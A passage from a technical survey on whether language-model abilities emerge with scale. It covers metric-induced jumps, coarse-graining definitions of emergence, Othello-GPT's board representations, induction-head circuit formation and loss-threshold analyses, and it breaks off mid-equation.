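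Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used only the smaller models to predict the largest model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and came within 0.05% of the actual result. Their formula, exp(−cN^(−α)) with positive c and α, has the same form as the one for p^L. This is good evidence that a strict score can be predictable when the measurements are fine enough. The method does not work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements, and on several tasks success grew faster than the formula allows.

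The original authors also had difficulty with multiple-choice tests. All three worked on a larger follow-up, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which covered five model families and twelve benchmarks. They measured how closely a model's result on each question tracked the computation spent on training. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the correct answer, but for only about 40% when they used its probability relative to the other options. Replacing this relative probability with the Brier score made almost no difference, and replacing it with accuracy lowered the correlations further.

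Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If the remaining 60% is divided evenly among three wrong options, each has 20% and the model chooses correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model chooses that one. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to include the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, as well as that of the correct one. A continuous metric can remove the apparent jump without making accuracy predictable.

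Schaeffer later became more cautious. In a 2024 podcast interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*, he said that models might have emergent abilities and that the question was still open. For him, the main lesson was that anyone predicting a capability must consider together how the model improves, the metric and the amount of test data.

### Whether the improvement underneath is smooth

Another objection, raised earlier by Wei and colleagues, is that strict scoring of the final answer cannot explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. According to the mirage argument, it does not rise suddenly. On the GPT-3 tasks, edit distance shows the individual tokens improving gradually, so those tasks have no sudden change to explain. But the derivation assumes that p improves smoothly. It does not explain why p improves, or what the larger models have learned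 that makes each token more likely to be right.

The improvement is also not smooth on every task. Wei points to a task of transliterating words from the phonetic alphabet, where LaMDA's loss has a large kink at the scale where the score rises. The argument assumes that loss improves smoothly with scale, and that premise fails for this task. Other researchers have since reported jumps under continuous metrics.

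Wei also answers two objections to how researchers draw the curves. Some critics say the jumps come from the logarithmic horizontal axis. Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others say the curve would look continuous with enough model sizes between the existing ones. Wei thinks this may be true, but says the curve would still be flat up to some size and then rise, so extending the flat part would still give the wrong forecast. That reply holds for forecasts based on the score alone, but measurements by Hu and colleagues suggest that some of the flat stretches are not really flat.

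His best examples are tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Under exact match, the score p^L rises whenever p does, so a steady rise in p cannot produce a falling score. On a multiple-choice test, the score can fall while the correct option gains probability, but only if a wrong option gains more. In either case, the dip reflects a real change in the probabilities the models assign, so the strict metric alone cannot have produced it.

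### A result about outputs

Soon after the paper appeared, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That remark is about compositional emergence, which the paper's experiments do not address. The experiments change how researchers score a model's outputs or how many they collect. Neither change affects the network itself, so the results are compatible with any internal mechanism.

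For example, suppose four models of increasing size score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a task. In each model, the behaviour depends on two parts, and disabling either one reduces the score to zero. The scaling curve is smooth, yet every model shows compositional emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly separates jumps created by a metric from mechanistic emergence, which it defines by a mechanism inside the model.

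## The view that emergence means new organisation inside the system

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think that the score curves at issue in the dispute over metrics cannot establish emergence, whether or not they jump. They would reserve the word for cases where a network succeeds at a task because it has formed a simpler internal representation. They argue that almost all features of language models have little to do with emergence in any technical sense, and that familiar terms such as learning and compression describe them adequately.

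### Coarse-graining

A coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with fewer, higher-level variables that still predict its behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues call a theory that uses such variables an effective theory, and give fluid dynamics as an example. A complete description of the molecules in a glass of water needs a position and a momentum for each one, or about 5 × 10²⁵ numbers. Fluid dynamics predicts the flow from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules.

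Let x be the detailed state of the system and y = g(x) the coarse description, where g gives many different states the same y. The description is good enough if, once y is known, also knowing x would not improve predictions of what the system does next. The higher-level variables then "screen off" the detail. Many summaries fail this test. For example, the sum of two internal numbers is enough if the system's next output is that sum, but not if the output is their product, because 1 and 5 have the same sum as 3 and 3 but a different product.

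Krakauer and colleagues stress that the definition does not require an abrupt change. In a gas, the random fluctuations around average values shrink roughly with the square root of the number of molecules, so the coarse description gets steadily more accurate as the gas gets larger.

### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that no definition of emergence is generally accepted. They require, at minimum, a compressed description that still predicts the system, and add that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold.

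| Condition | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding components produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Molecules forming a fluid |
| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change produces such an organisation | Magnetisation changing with temperature |
| Compression | The system itself uses a compressed representation | Sensory perception |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" that encodes regularities | Filters in the visual system |
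| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with different tasks | Spatial maps in the brain that also handle non-spatial information |

Only criticality involves a sudden change, and even there the new description is what matters. Compression adds a stronger requirement, that the system itself use the summary. Water does not use the fluid dynamics with which physicists describe it, whereas a network can compute with a summary of its input. Krakauer and colleagues regard this use of a summary as the strongest evidence of emergence through compression.

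They apply the conditions to double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. They do not count the curve as evidence of emergence, because simple regression can produce it too. They are more persuaded by unpublished work in which the peak of the curve coincides with a change in the statistics of the network's weights. They also doubt the comparison between jumps in language models and phase transitions, because a physicist can vary temperature alone, while "scale" combines huge numbers of interdependent parameters and pieces of text.

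### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and together produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure, which is a collective property of its atoms. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, so behaviour that seems to arise from the parts may be structure copied from the training text.

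For knowledge-in systems, they therefore want an account of both the local mechanism and the global property. In flocking, one of their examples, each bird keeps some distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. Observing only the flock, or only a model's test scores, would not be enough.

They also write that a property "programmed" by extensive training would hardly count as emergent. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly everything a trained network does well. But they accept flocks and visual filters as emergent, and evolution or learning produced those, so training alone can't disqualify a property. A more workable criterion is whether the training directly rewarded the property. If a network is rewarded only for predicting moves in a game, its correct moves would not count as emergent, but an internal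 picture of the board could.

### A program that works only when complete

If training assembles a program inside a network, and the program does nothing until its last piece, such as a control loop, is in place, performance jumps when that piece is added. Krakauer and colleagues deny that this makes the improvement emergent. They argue that with enough data and parameters, training could fit a network to every detail of the outside world separately, so that it had no coarse-grained model and didn't need one. Such a network could still improve suddenly each time training completed a piece of machinery.

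This is a good argument against inferring emergence from a jump, but it doesn't show that the completed program lacks a simple description. A sorting program has a very short one, since its output is always the same items in order. Krakauer and colleagues say that all engineered systems have to screen off irrelevant detail, but that because these systems arise by design, people rarely call them emergent. The program is also a clear case of compositional emergence, because neither the loop nor the rest of the program does anything alone. Whether it meets their stricter standard depends on how it works, which can't be inferred from the jump.

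Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, similarly objects that definitions based on scaling curves are "too phenomenological", because they leave out internal mechanisms and imply that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. He imagines researchers who only ever use models large enough to acquire every ability easily. They would have no failures in small models to compare with, so they could not call any ability emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, even though the abilities would have the same causes as they do now.

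Havlík considers a network's abilities emergent because they come from neurons working together and no neuron has them alone. He draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a property weakly emergent if nobody can derive it from the parts except by simulating the system. Krakauer and colleagues require almost the reverse, since a system meets their test only if a higher-level law offers a shortcut to its behaviour. A system can still pass both tests, because people can discover such a law by observation without deriving it from the parts. But Havlík's view makes every ability of a deep network emergent, a drawback it shares with the broader of CSET's two definitions.

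### Othello-GPT

The best-studied test of the stricter standard is Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square.

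The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, with no board and no rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data.

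They trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from the network's activations, to look for a board inside the network. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got more than 20% of squares wrong when labelling each one black, white or empty. More complex probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found a simpler description of the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and linear probes became up to 99.6% accurate.

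A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that cannot occur in a legal game, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a vector to the activations in each layer.

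Krakauer and colleagues describe Othello-GPT as a possible case of emergence through compression, but see only weak evidence that the board representation causes the correct predictions. The editing experiments provide stronger evidence than this suggests, especially those on unreachable boards, which the network could not have encountered in training. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than it identified the full board, and did so more often as the game went on. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use more than one method.

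Krakauer and colleagues point out that none of this involved scaling. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board state even from a one-layer version of the model.

### A model of the board or a bag of heuristics

Krakauer and colleagues also question whether the internal model is as compact as it looks. Some researchers describe it as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it everywhere. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

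The network's design may encourage such rules. A person can update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer cannot repeat a step in this way. It would need one layer per move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested how well simple rules could predict each neuron's activity from the state of the board and the latest move. The rules were decision trees at most four yes-or-no questions deep. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network remained accurate when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons instead.

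They also disabled the neurons associated with one pattern of discs that makes a move to a particular square legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore describe what these neurons do, but the network could usually find the move without those neurons.

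The two readings are compatible. The network represents the board, and it uses heuristics to work out the board and to choose moves from it. Fluid dynamics has simple variables connected by simple laws, whereas Othello-GPT appears to compute with its simple variables in a complicated way.

A linear probe for the board uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later replaced these with a set of vectors for squares, another for states, and a way of combining the two. Their probe has 58% as many parameters and is still 99% accurate, whereas a general compression method was 85% accurate at the same size. They do not claim that the network itself represents the board in this form.

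The board model does worst at generalisation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained Othello networks on small sets of new examples in which the answer depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer with no Othello training. They also retrained Mamba networks, which have a different design, to output the board. The resulting boards often contained errors but gave the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover just "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

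Grouping boards by their legal moves is also a coarse-graining, but the group alone is too coarse to predict what comes next. Two boards can have the same legal moves now and different ones a move later.

The training data also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games does not have this problem. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models learned the board layout, with similar features, so the representation is not unique to one network. Othello-GPT trained on random games thus meets Krakauer and colleagues' minimum reasonably well for the task it learned, but there is little sign that its board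 model carries over to other tasks.

### Whether the standard is too strict

Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard for emergent intelligence, by which they mean using coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists apply to gravity, electricity and sound. Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that much human thinking would fail this test. In one experiment he cites, people read about a general who divided an army so that small groups could reach a fortress by different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. Only 3 of 15 thought of aiming weak rays from several directions when they weren't told the story was relevant. Similarly, chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov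 concludes that expertise is mostly a large store of specialised patterns, which resemble the heuristics in Othello-GPT.

Kilov criticises Krakauer and colleagues' account of intelligence, and they could reply that expertise of this kind is a capability without being emergent. Their standard for emergence would then concern how an ability works rather than how good it is. A network that relied entirely on separate rules could fail to meet that standard and still outperform one that met it.

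A harder problem is that the verdict depends on which descriptions researchers have thought of. Nanda and colleagues studied the same trained network as Li and colleagues, but found a simple linear description only when they changed the labels. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic as saying that a faithful account of their language model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". The size of that graph may be due to the model itself or to the methods available at the time. Finding a compact description that predicts the network is good evidence that the network meets the standard, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it does not.

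### Interaction without a compact description

Even with perfect methods, some behaviour that arises from interacting parts would have no simple higher-level description, though other such behaviour would. For example, a device might have twenty sensors, each reading one on-off switch, and report whether the number of switches that are on is odd. If the switches are set at random and any one sensor fails, the device can do no better than guess. The ability therefore depends on all twenty sensors together, but a single variable, whether the count is odd, predicts every answer.

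In a different task, the device has to report the entry for the current switch setting in a table filled by coin tosses, with one toss for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings. With all its sensors the device is always right, and with only one it is barely better than guessing, so the parts interact here too. But the table almost certainly has no useful summary. A table with N entries can be filled in 2^N ways, and there are fewer than 2^(N−10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the table. Fewer than one table in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits out of about a million.

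A system can have a compact description even if its parts don't interact. In an ideal gas, the molecules don't affect one another and each pushes slightly on the walls, but pressure summarises their total effect.

| | Compact description | No compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Parts interact | Reporting whether the count is odd | Reporting entries from a random table |
| Contributions add up | Pressure of an ideal gas | Cost of any selection from twenty items with unrelated prices |

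Krakauer and colleagues' standard excludes the random table, and would exclude any network circuit that worked like it, however closely the circuit's parts interacted. That is reasonable if "emergent" is meant to mark behaviour that people can predict and control at a higher level. But excluding a circuit on these grounds does not show that its parts act separately. Compositional emergence requires only that the parts interact, so the random table qualifies.

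The two properties also need different experiments. Ablation can reveal an interaction, but researchers have to do more to show that a compact description exists. They have to propose higher-level variables and check that these predict what the network does, including after an edit. The board edits in Othello-GPT test for a compact description in this way, and they would have been just as informative if nobody had identified any neurons that help compute the board.

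## The view that a jump shows a mechanism being assembled

Krakauer and colleagues argued that a sudden improvement need not be emergence, using the example of a program that does nothing until its last piece is in place. Other researchers think that many real jumps come about in roughly this way. In their view, an ability depends on a circuit with several parts, which is of little use until the parts work together, and performance then rises sharply. This would connect the two meanings of emergence, because compositional emergence inside the network would explain the jump in its scores. Much of the evidence comes from one small circuit, the induction head.

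### How an induction head works

If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, B is a reasonable guess when A appears again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a surname split into the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared in a text, a model can predict "urs" after another "D".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that makes this guess. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position so far, and attends most to the positions whose keys match best. On the text A B ... A, the circuit works as follows.

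1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward. The position of B now also carries the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer (the induction head proper) has a query that amounts to a search for a position whose predecessor was A. The key at B's position matches.
3. The induction head attends to B and copies it to the output, which makes B more likely as the next token.

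The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it also works for pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by using repeated sequences of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match and raise that token's probability.

Neither head can do this alone. The previous-token head can copy to the second A's position the token just before it, but not the token that followed the first A. Without that head, each key represents only the token at its own position, so a query for A matches the earlier A instead of B. On random sequences, the pair therefore behaves like the invented case in which both parts are needed. In ordinary text, the previous-token head is somewhat useful on its own, because the last two words predict the next word better than the last word alone does.

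An ordinary one-layer transformer lacks the circuit because heads in the same layer work in parallel. None can read another's output, so the key at B's position cannot yet contain A. A large enough one-layer transformer could still do the task, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do it. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the one-layer transformer's size would have to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

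The two heads can also divide the work differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The later head then attends to the position right after it. This version also needs heads in two layers.

### In-context learning arrives in a narrow window

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training to test whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. Both losses depend on the model's general skill, so the difference shows how much the extra context helps.

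In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. In the small models, the rise came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. At a difference of 0.4, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it. More than 75% of the final in-context learning formed during this rise.

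Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the overall training loss curve showed a small bump. Even a small bump is a large effect for a single change, because the loss averages over everything the model predicts. The one-layer model showed neither the bump nor the heads, and it never developed much in-context learning.

Predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book fit the same explanation. After the change, models were much better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the passage. They were worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Unlike a general improvement in prediction, a mechanism that copies whatever followed the same word last time would explain that mistake.

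Timing alone can't establish the cause, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. Perhaps the models first learned to pass information between layers at this point, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible. The timing is also less exact for the large models, which had about 15 saved versions each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

### Moving the circuit and removing it

A change to the design of the network provided a stronger test. Olsson and colleagues replaced the key k_j at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

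s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1),

where each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", the key at B's position contains information about A without help from another head, so one layer can do the work of two. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it. They did, and models with two layers acquired it earlier than their ordinary counterparts.

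*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, explains that ablation, or removing a head from a trained model, shows whether the model needs that head but not whether the ability developed because the circuit formed. Smeared keys add evidence on this second question because they change when the circuit can form, and the timing of the ability changed with it. However, smeared keys make every use of the previous token easier, so other circuits may have contributed to the improvement. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

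Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing heads from saved versions of the small models. In models built only from attention layers, induction heads seemed to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the change to the end of training. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers. The MLP layers may transform what a head has copied, so the effect of removing the head is harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters.

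They graded their own evidence according to the type of model and the strength of the claim.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

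Part of the evidence for the large models comes from individual heads that do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also linked words in a sentence to their counterparts in its translation. Another, given lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but they cover too few tasks to show how much of in-context learning depends on those heads.

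More recently, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) intervened on the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, they estimated which training samples contributed most to forming induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models after excluding or repeating up to 10% of the samples. Excluding the influential samples delayed or suppressed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form earlier, whereas the same changes to random samples had little effect. In-context learning changed along with the heads, and Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence linking the two. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because many of the influential samples were highly repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML, which could also train other ways of using context.

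An account of how the circuit was first assembled may describe a different set of heads from the one in the finished model. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads at ten points in the training of each of three models that use about a billion parameters at a time. Two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit already qualified as induction heads within the first 2% of training. But many other early induction heads later lost that role, and new ones formed. Of all the heads that were in the early or final circuit, only about a third were in both.

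### Freezing parts of the circuit during training

Training proceeds by small improvements, so if neither head helps without the other, it is puzzling that training ever produces the pair. With both missing, a small change to one should improve nothing. Nanda's explanation, which he labels speculative, is that neither head is ever completely missing. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous one, which makes a crude induction head slightly useful. Each improvement in one head then increases the benefit of improving the other, so progress accelerates.

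Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested how the parts interact by holding some of them fixed while the rest of the network learned. Their two-layer, attention-only transformers saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The models had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so a model had to find the answer in the sequence. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, because the models had learned only to choose one of the two labels in the sequence. It then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

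The researchers divided the circuit into three subcircuits. The first passes each token's predecessor forward, the second matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. They made different combinations of these subcircuits behave correctly from the first step of training, a method they call clamping.

| Clamped from the start | Still to be learned | How the loss fell |
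|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three subcircuits | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Passing forward | Matching and copying | A plateau, then a sharper drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Passing forward and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Passing forward and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| Passing forward and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

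The clear plateaus and drops occurred when the network had to learn at least two subcircuits together. Copying the right token also affected the timing, although researchers had usually concentrated on how the circuit finds that token and assumed that copying it was easy.

Singh and colleagues explain the pattern with a toy model that has to learn the product of several vectors. The same effect appears with single numbers. Suppose the target is 1, the network's output is ab, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Training changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). If both start at 0.01, each at first changes at about a hundredth of the speed it would if the other were already 1.

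When b is fixed at 1, the loss falls from 0.49 to 0.07 in one unit of time. When a and b are both learned, the loss is still 0.46 after three units but drops to 0.05 by the fifth. With three numbers that all start at 0.01, the plateau lasts nearly 100 units. The numbers grow continuously, but the loss drops suddenly because each number makes the others grow faster as it increases.

This kind of assembly differs from the program with a missing control loop because no single part of the circuit has to arrive last. The parts can improve gradually and together, and the jump comes when their product becomes large enough to matter. The assembly view is better supported in this form, at least for induction heads.

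Heads within one layer behaved differently from the subcircuits. Removing any one of the eight heads in the second layer barely affected accuracy. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. This resembles the invented case in which either part is enough and the interaction is negative. Removing one head at a time can therefore make useful heads look unimportant, a problem that Olsson and colleagues also raise about their own ablations.

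In this study, networks with only one working head in the second layer still had a plateau and then a sudden drop in loss, so the jump does not depend on adding up several induction heads. The jump largely disappeared when only one subcircuit was left to learn, which suggests that it comes from having to learn more than one. Barez and colleagues cite the study for a different explanation, that a sharp jump can arise when many heads improve gradually and their contributions add up.

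The division into subcircuits also helps explain the timing of the jump. More classes of character delayed it by slowing the matching, and more labels delayed it by slowing the copying. Competing solutions can also delay a circuit. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers that learned an artificial language in stages. They first treated all tokens as equally likely, then predicted from how often each token had appeared, and finally switched rapidly to using pairs of neighbouring tokens. The simpler solution based on single tokens seems to have delayed the better one based on pairs.

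Singh and colleagues could control every part because their networks and task were tiny. No one knows whether the same three subcircuits set the timing in a large language model.

### Giving an earlier model the later attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues looked for a similar bottleneck in real language models, the Pythia family. In the patching experiment described earlier, they took the last checkpoint before an ability appeared and replaced attention patterns in its heads with those from the next checkpoint.

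After doing this for one head at a time, they selected the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the correct token. Patching all 16 at once recovered most of the improvement, so the ability appeared a checkpoint early. The method worked on the repeated number sequence described earlier, and also on completing a word that had already occurred, continuing a numbered list and choosing the right person in a sentence about two people. In the last task, one head had given much of its attention to "John", the wrong answer, and shifted most of that attention to "Mary", the right one.

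The result suggests that the rest of the earlier network could already use the right attention patterns but could not yet produce them. This fits the idea of a missing part better than it fits the toy model, in which everything improves together. But the patch supplies the places to attend to in one particular text, which are the result of a search, not the ability to search. The researchers also chose the heads for raising the probability of that answer, so some of the recovery comes from the selection.

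Even a simple ability like copying did not arrive all at once. The probability of the right token jumped at different points in training for different examples. The influential heads overlapped between examples by an average of 23% in the largest model, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The models thus seem to reuse parts of a common circuit, but something else must determine when that circuit starts to work on a given text.

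How abrupt a jump looks also depends on how often checkpoints were saved. After the first 512 steps, they are about 1,000 steps apart, or roughly 2 billion training tokens. A rise between neighbouring checkpoints is sudden compared with the whole run of about 300 billion tokens, but it could have taken many hundreds of steps.

### A task with known attention patterns

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. The model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if the sum of three particular input bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, the output is Ax modulo 2, where x is the input and A is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. To compute an output bit, the model has to attend to the three positions marked by ones in the corresponding row. As with the device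 that has twenty sensors, knowing all but one of the relevant bits does not help predict the output.

A one-layer transformer learned this task in steps, with long plateaus in the loss followed by sudden drops. One drop, examined in detail, came when two heads together found the right positions for a single row of A. Networks trained with other seeds learned the rows in a different order.

The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. The plateaus disappeared, and the networks learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight ones per row, the networks made hardly any progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but finished in under 1,000 with it. This is strong evidence that finding the attention pattern was the bottleneck, since the bonus left the rest of the calculation for the network to learn.

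Longer inputs made the search much harder. With 32 input bits, the networks almost always failed within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them. Some of the difficulty comes from the transformer's design. MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with a learned way of mixing fixed positions, learned the task about ten times faster. It did worse on a second artificial task, in which the relevant positions formed a moving window. A jump caused by a slow search may therefore depend as much on the type of network as on the ability being learned.

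### From training time to model scale

These experiments mostly show abrupt changes over training time, which don't by themselves explain emergence with scale. Baherwani and colleagues link the two by showing that larger Pythia models usually learned the tasks earlier. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a larger model was more likely to have made the jump before training ended. Performance could therefore stay flat up to some model size and then rise, even if small and large models assemble the same kind of circuit.

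Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models find the patterns sooner because they have more heads, and each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Adding heads did improve learning on the artificial tasks. With the network's total width fixed, 128 very small heads could still learn the matrix task, although they were slower than fewer, larger heads on the moving-window task. The Pythia results are consistent with this explanation, but they cannot isolate the effect of the number of heads because larger Pythia models also differ in other ways.

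Induction heads are a poor example of emergence with scale. Olsson and colleagues found them in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and in-context learning on their measure ended at about the same level in all of them. The only threshold in size was between one layer and two. The circuit needs a head in one layer to pass information about the previous token to a head in a later layer, so anyone who understood it could have predicted that one-layer models would lack it. One-layer models gained the ability when "smeared keys", which mix each token's key with the previous token's, supplied that information directly.

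The evidence is also limited to simple abilities. Baherwani and colleagues note that their tasks are elementary and that their language models all have fewer than a billion parameters. The attention patterns in their artificial tasks depend on position, whereas an induction head has to match by content, and models may learn the two differently. None of these experiments tracks how a circuit forms for the exam questions or word problems in the best-known scaling curves, so applying the explanation to those jumps is still conjecture.

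## Whether the jumps survive continuous metrics and repeated training

If strict scoring creates the jumps, a continuous metric should remove them, but if a jump comes from a circuit that has started to work, the model's probabilities should also change abruptly. Testing this also requires repeated training runs with different seeds at each size, because most published scaling curves have only one run per size, and another seed might have produced a different curve.

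### Ability plotted against loss

In the 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, so loss may be a better guide than size to how much a model has learned.

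They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same basic design, the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and the same method of splitting text into tokens. On all 12 benchmarks, models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. Published results for LLaMA, Meta's open models, mostly fitted this pattern.

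On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these four benchmarks.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N as

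L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

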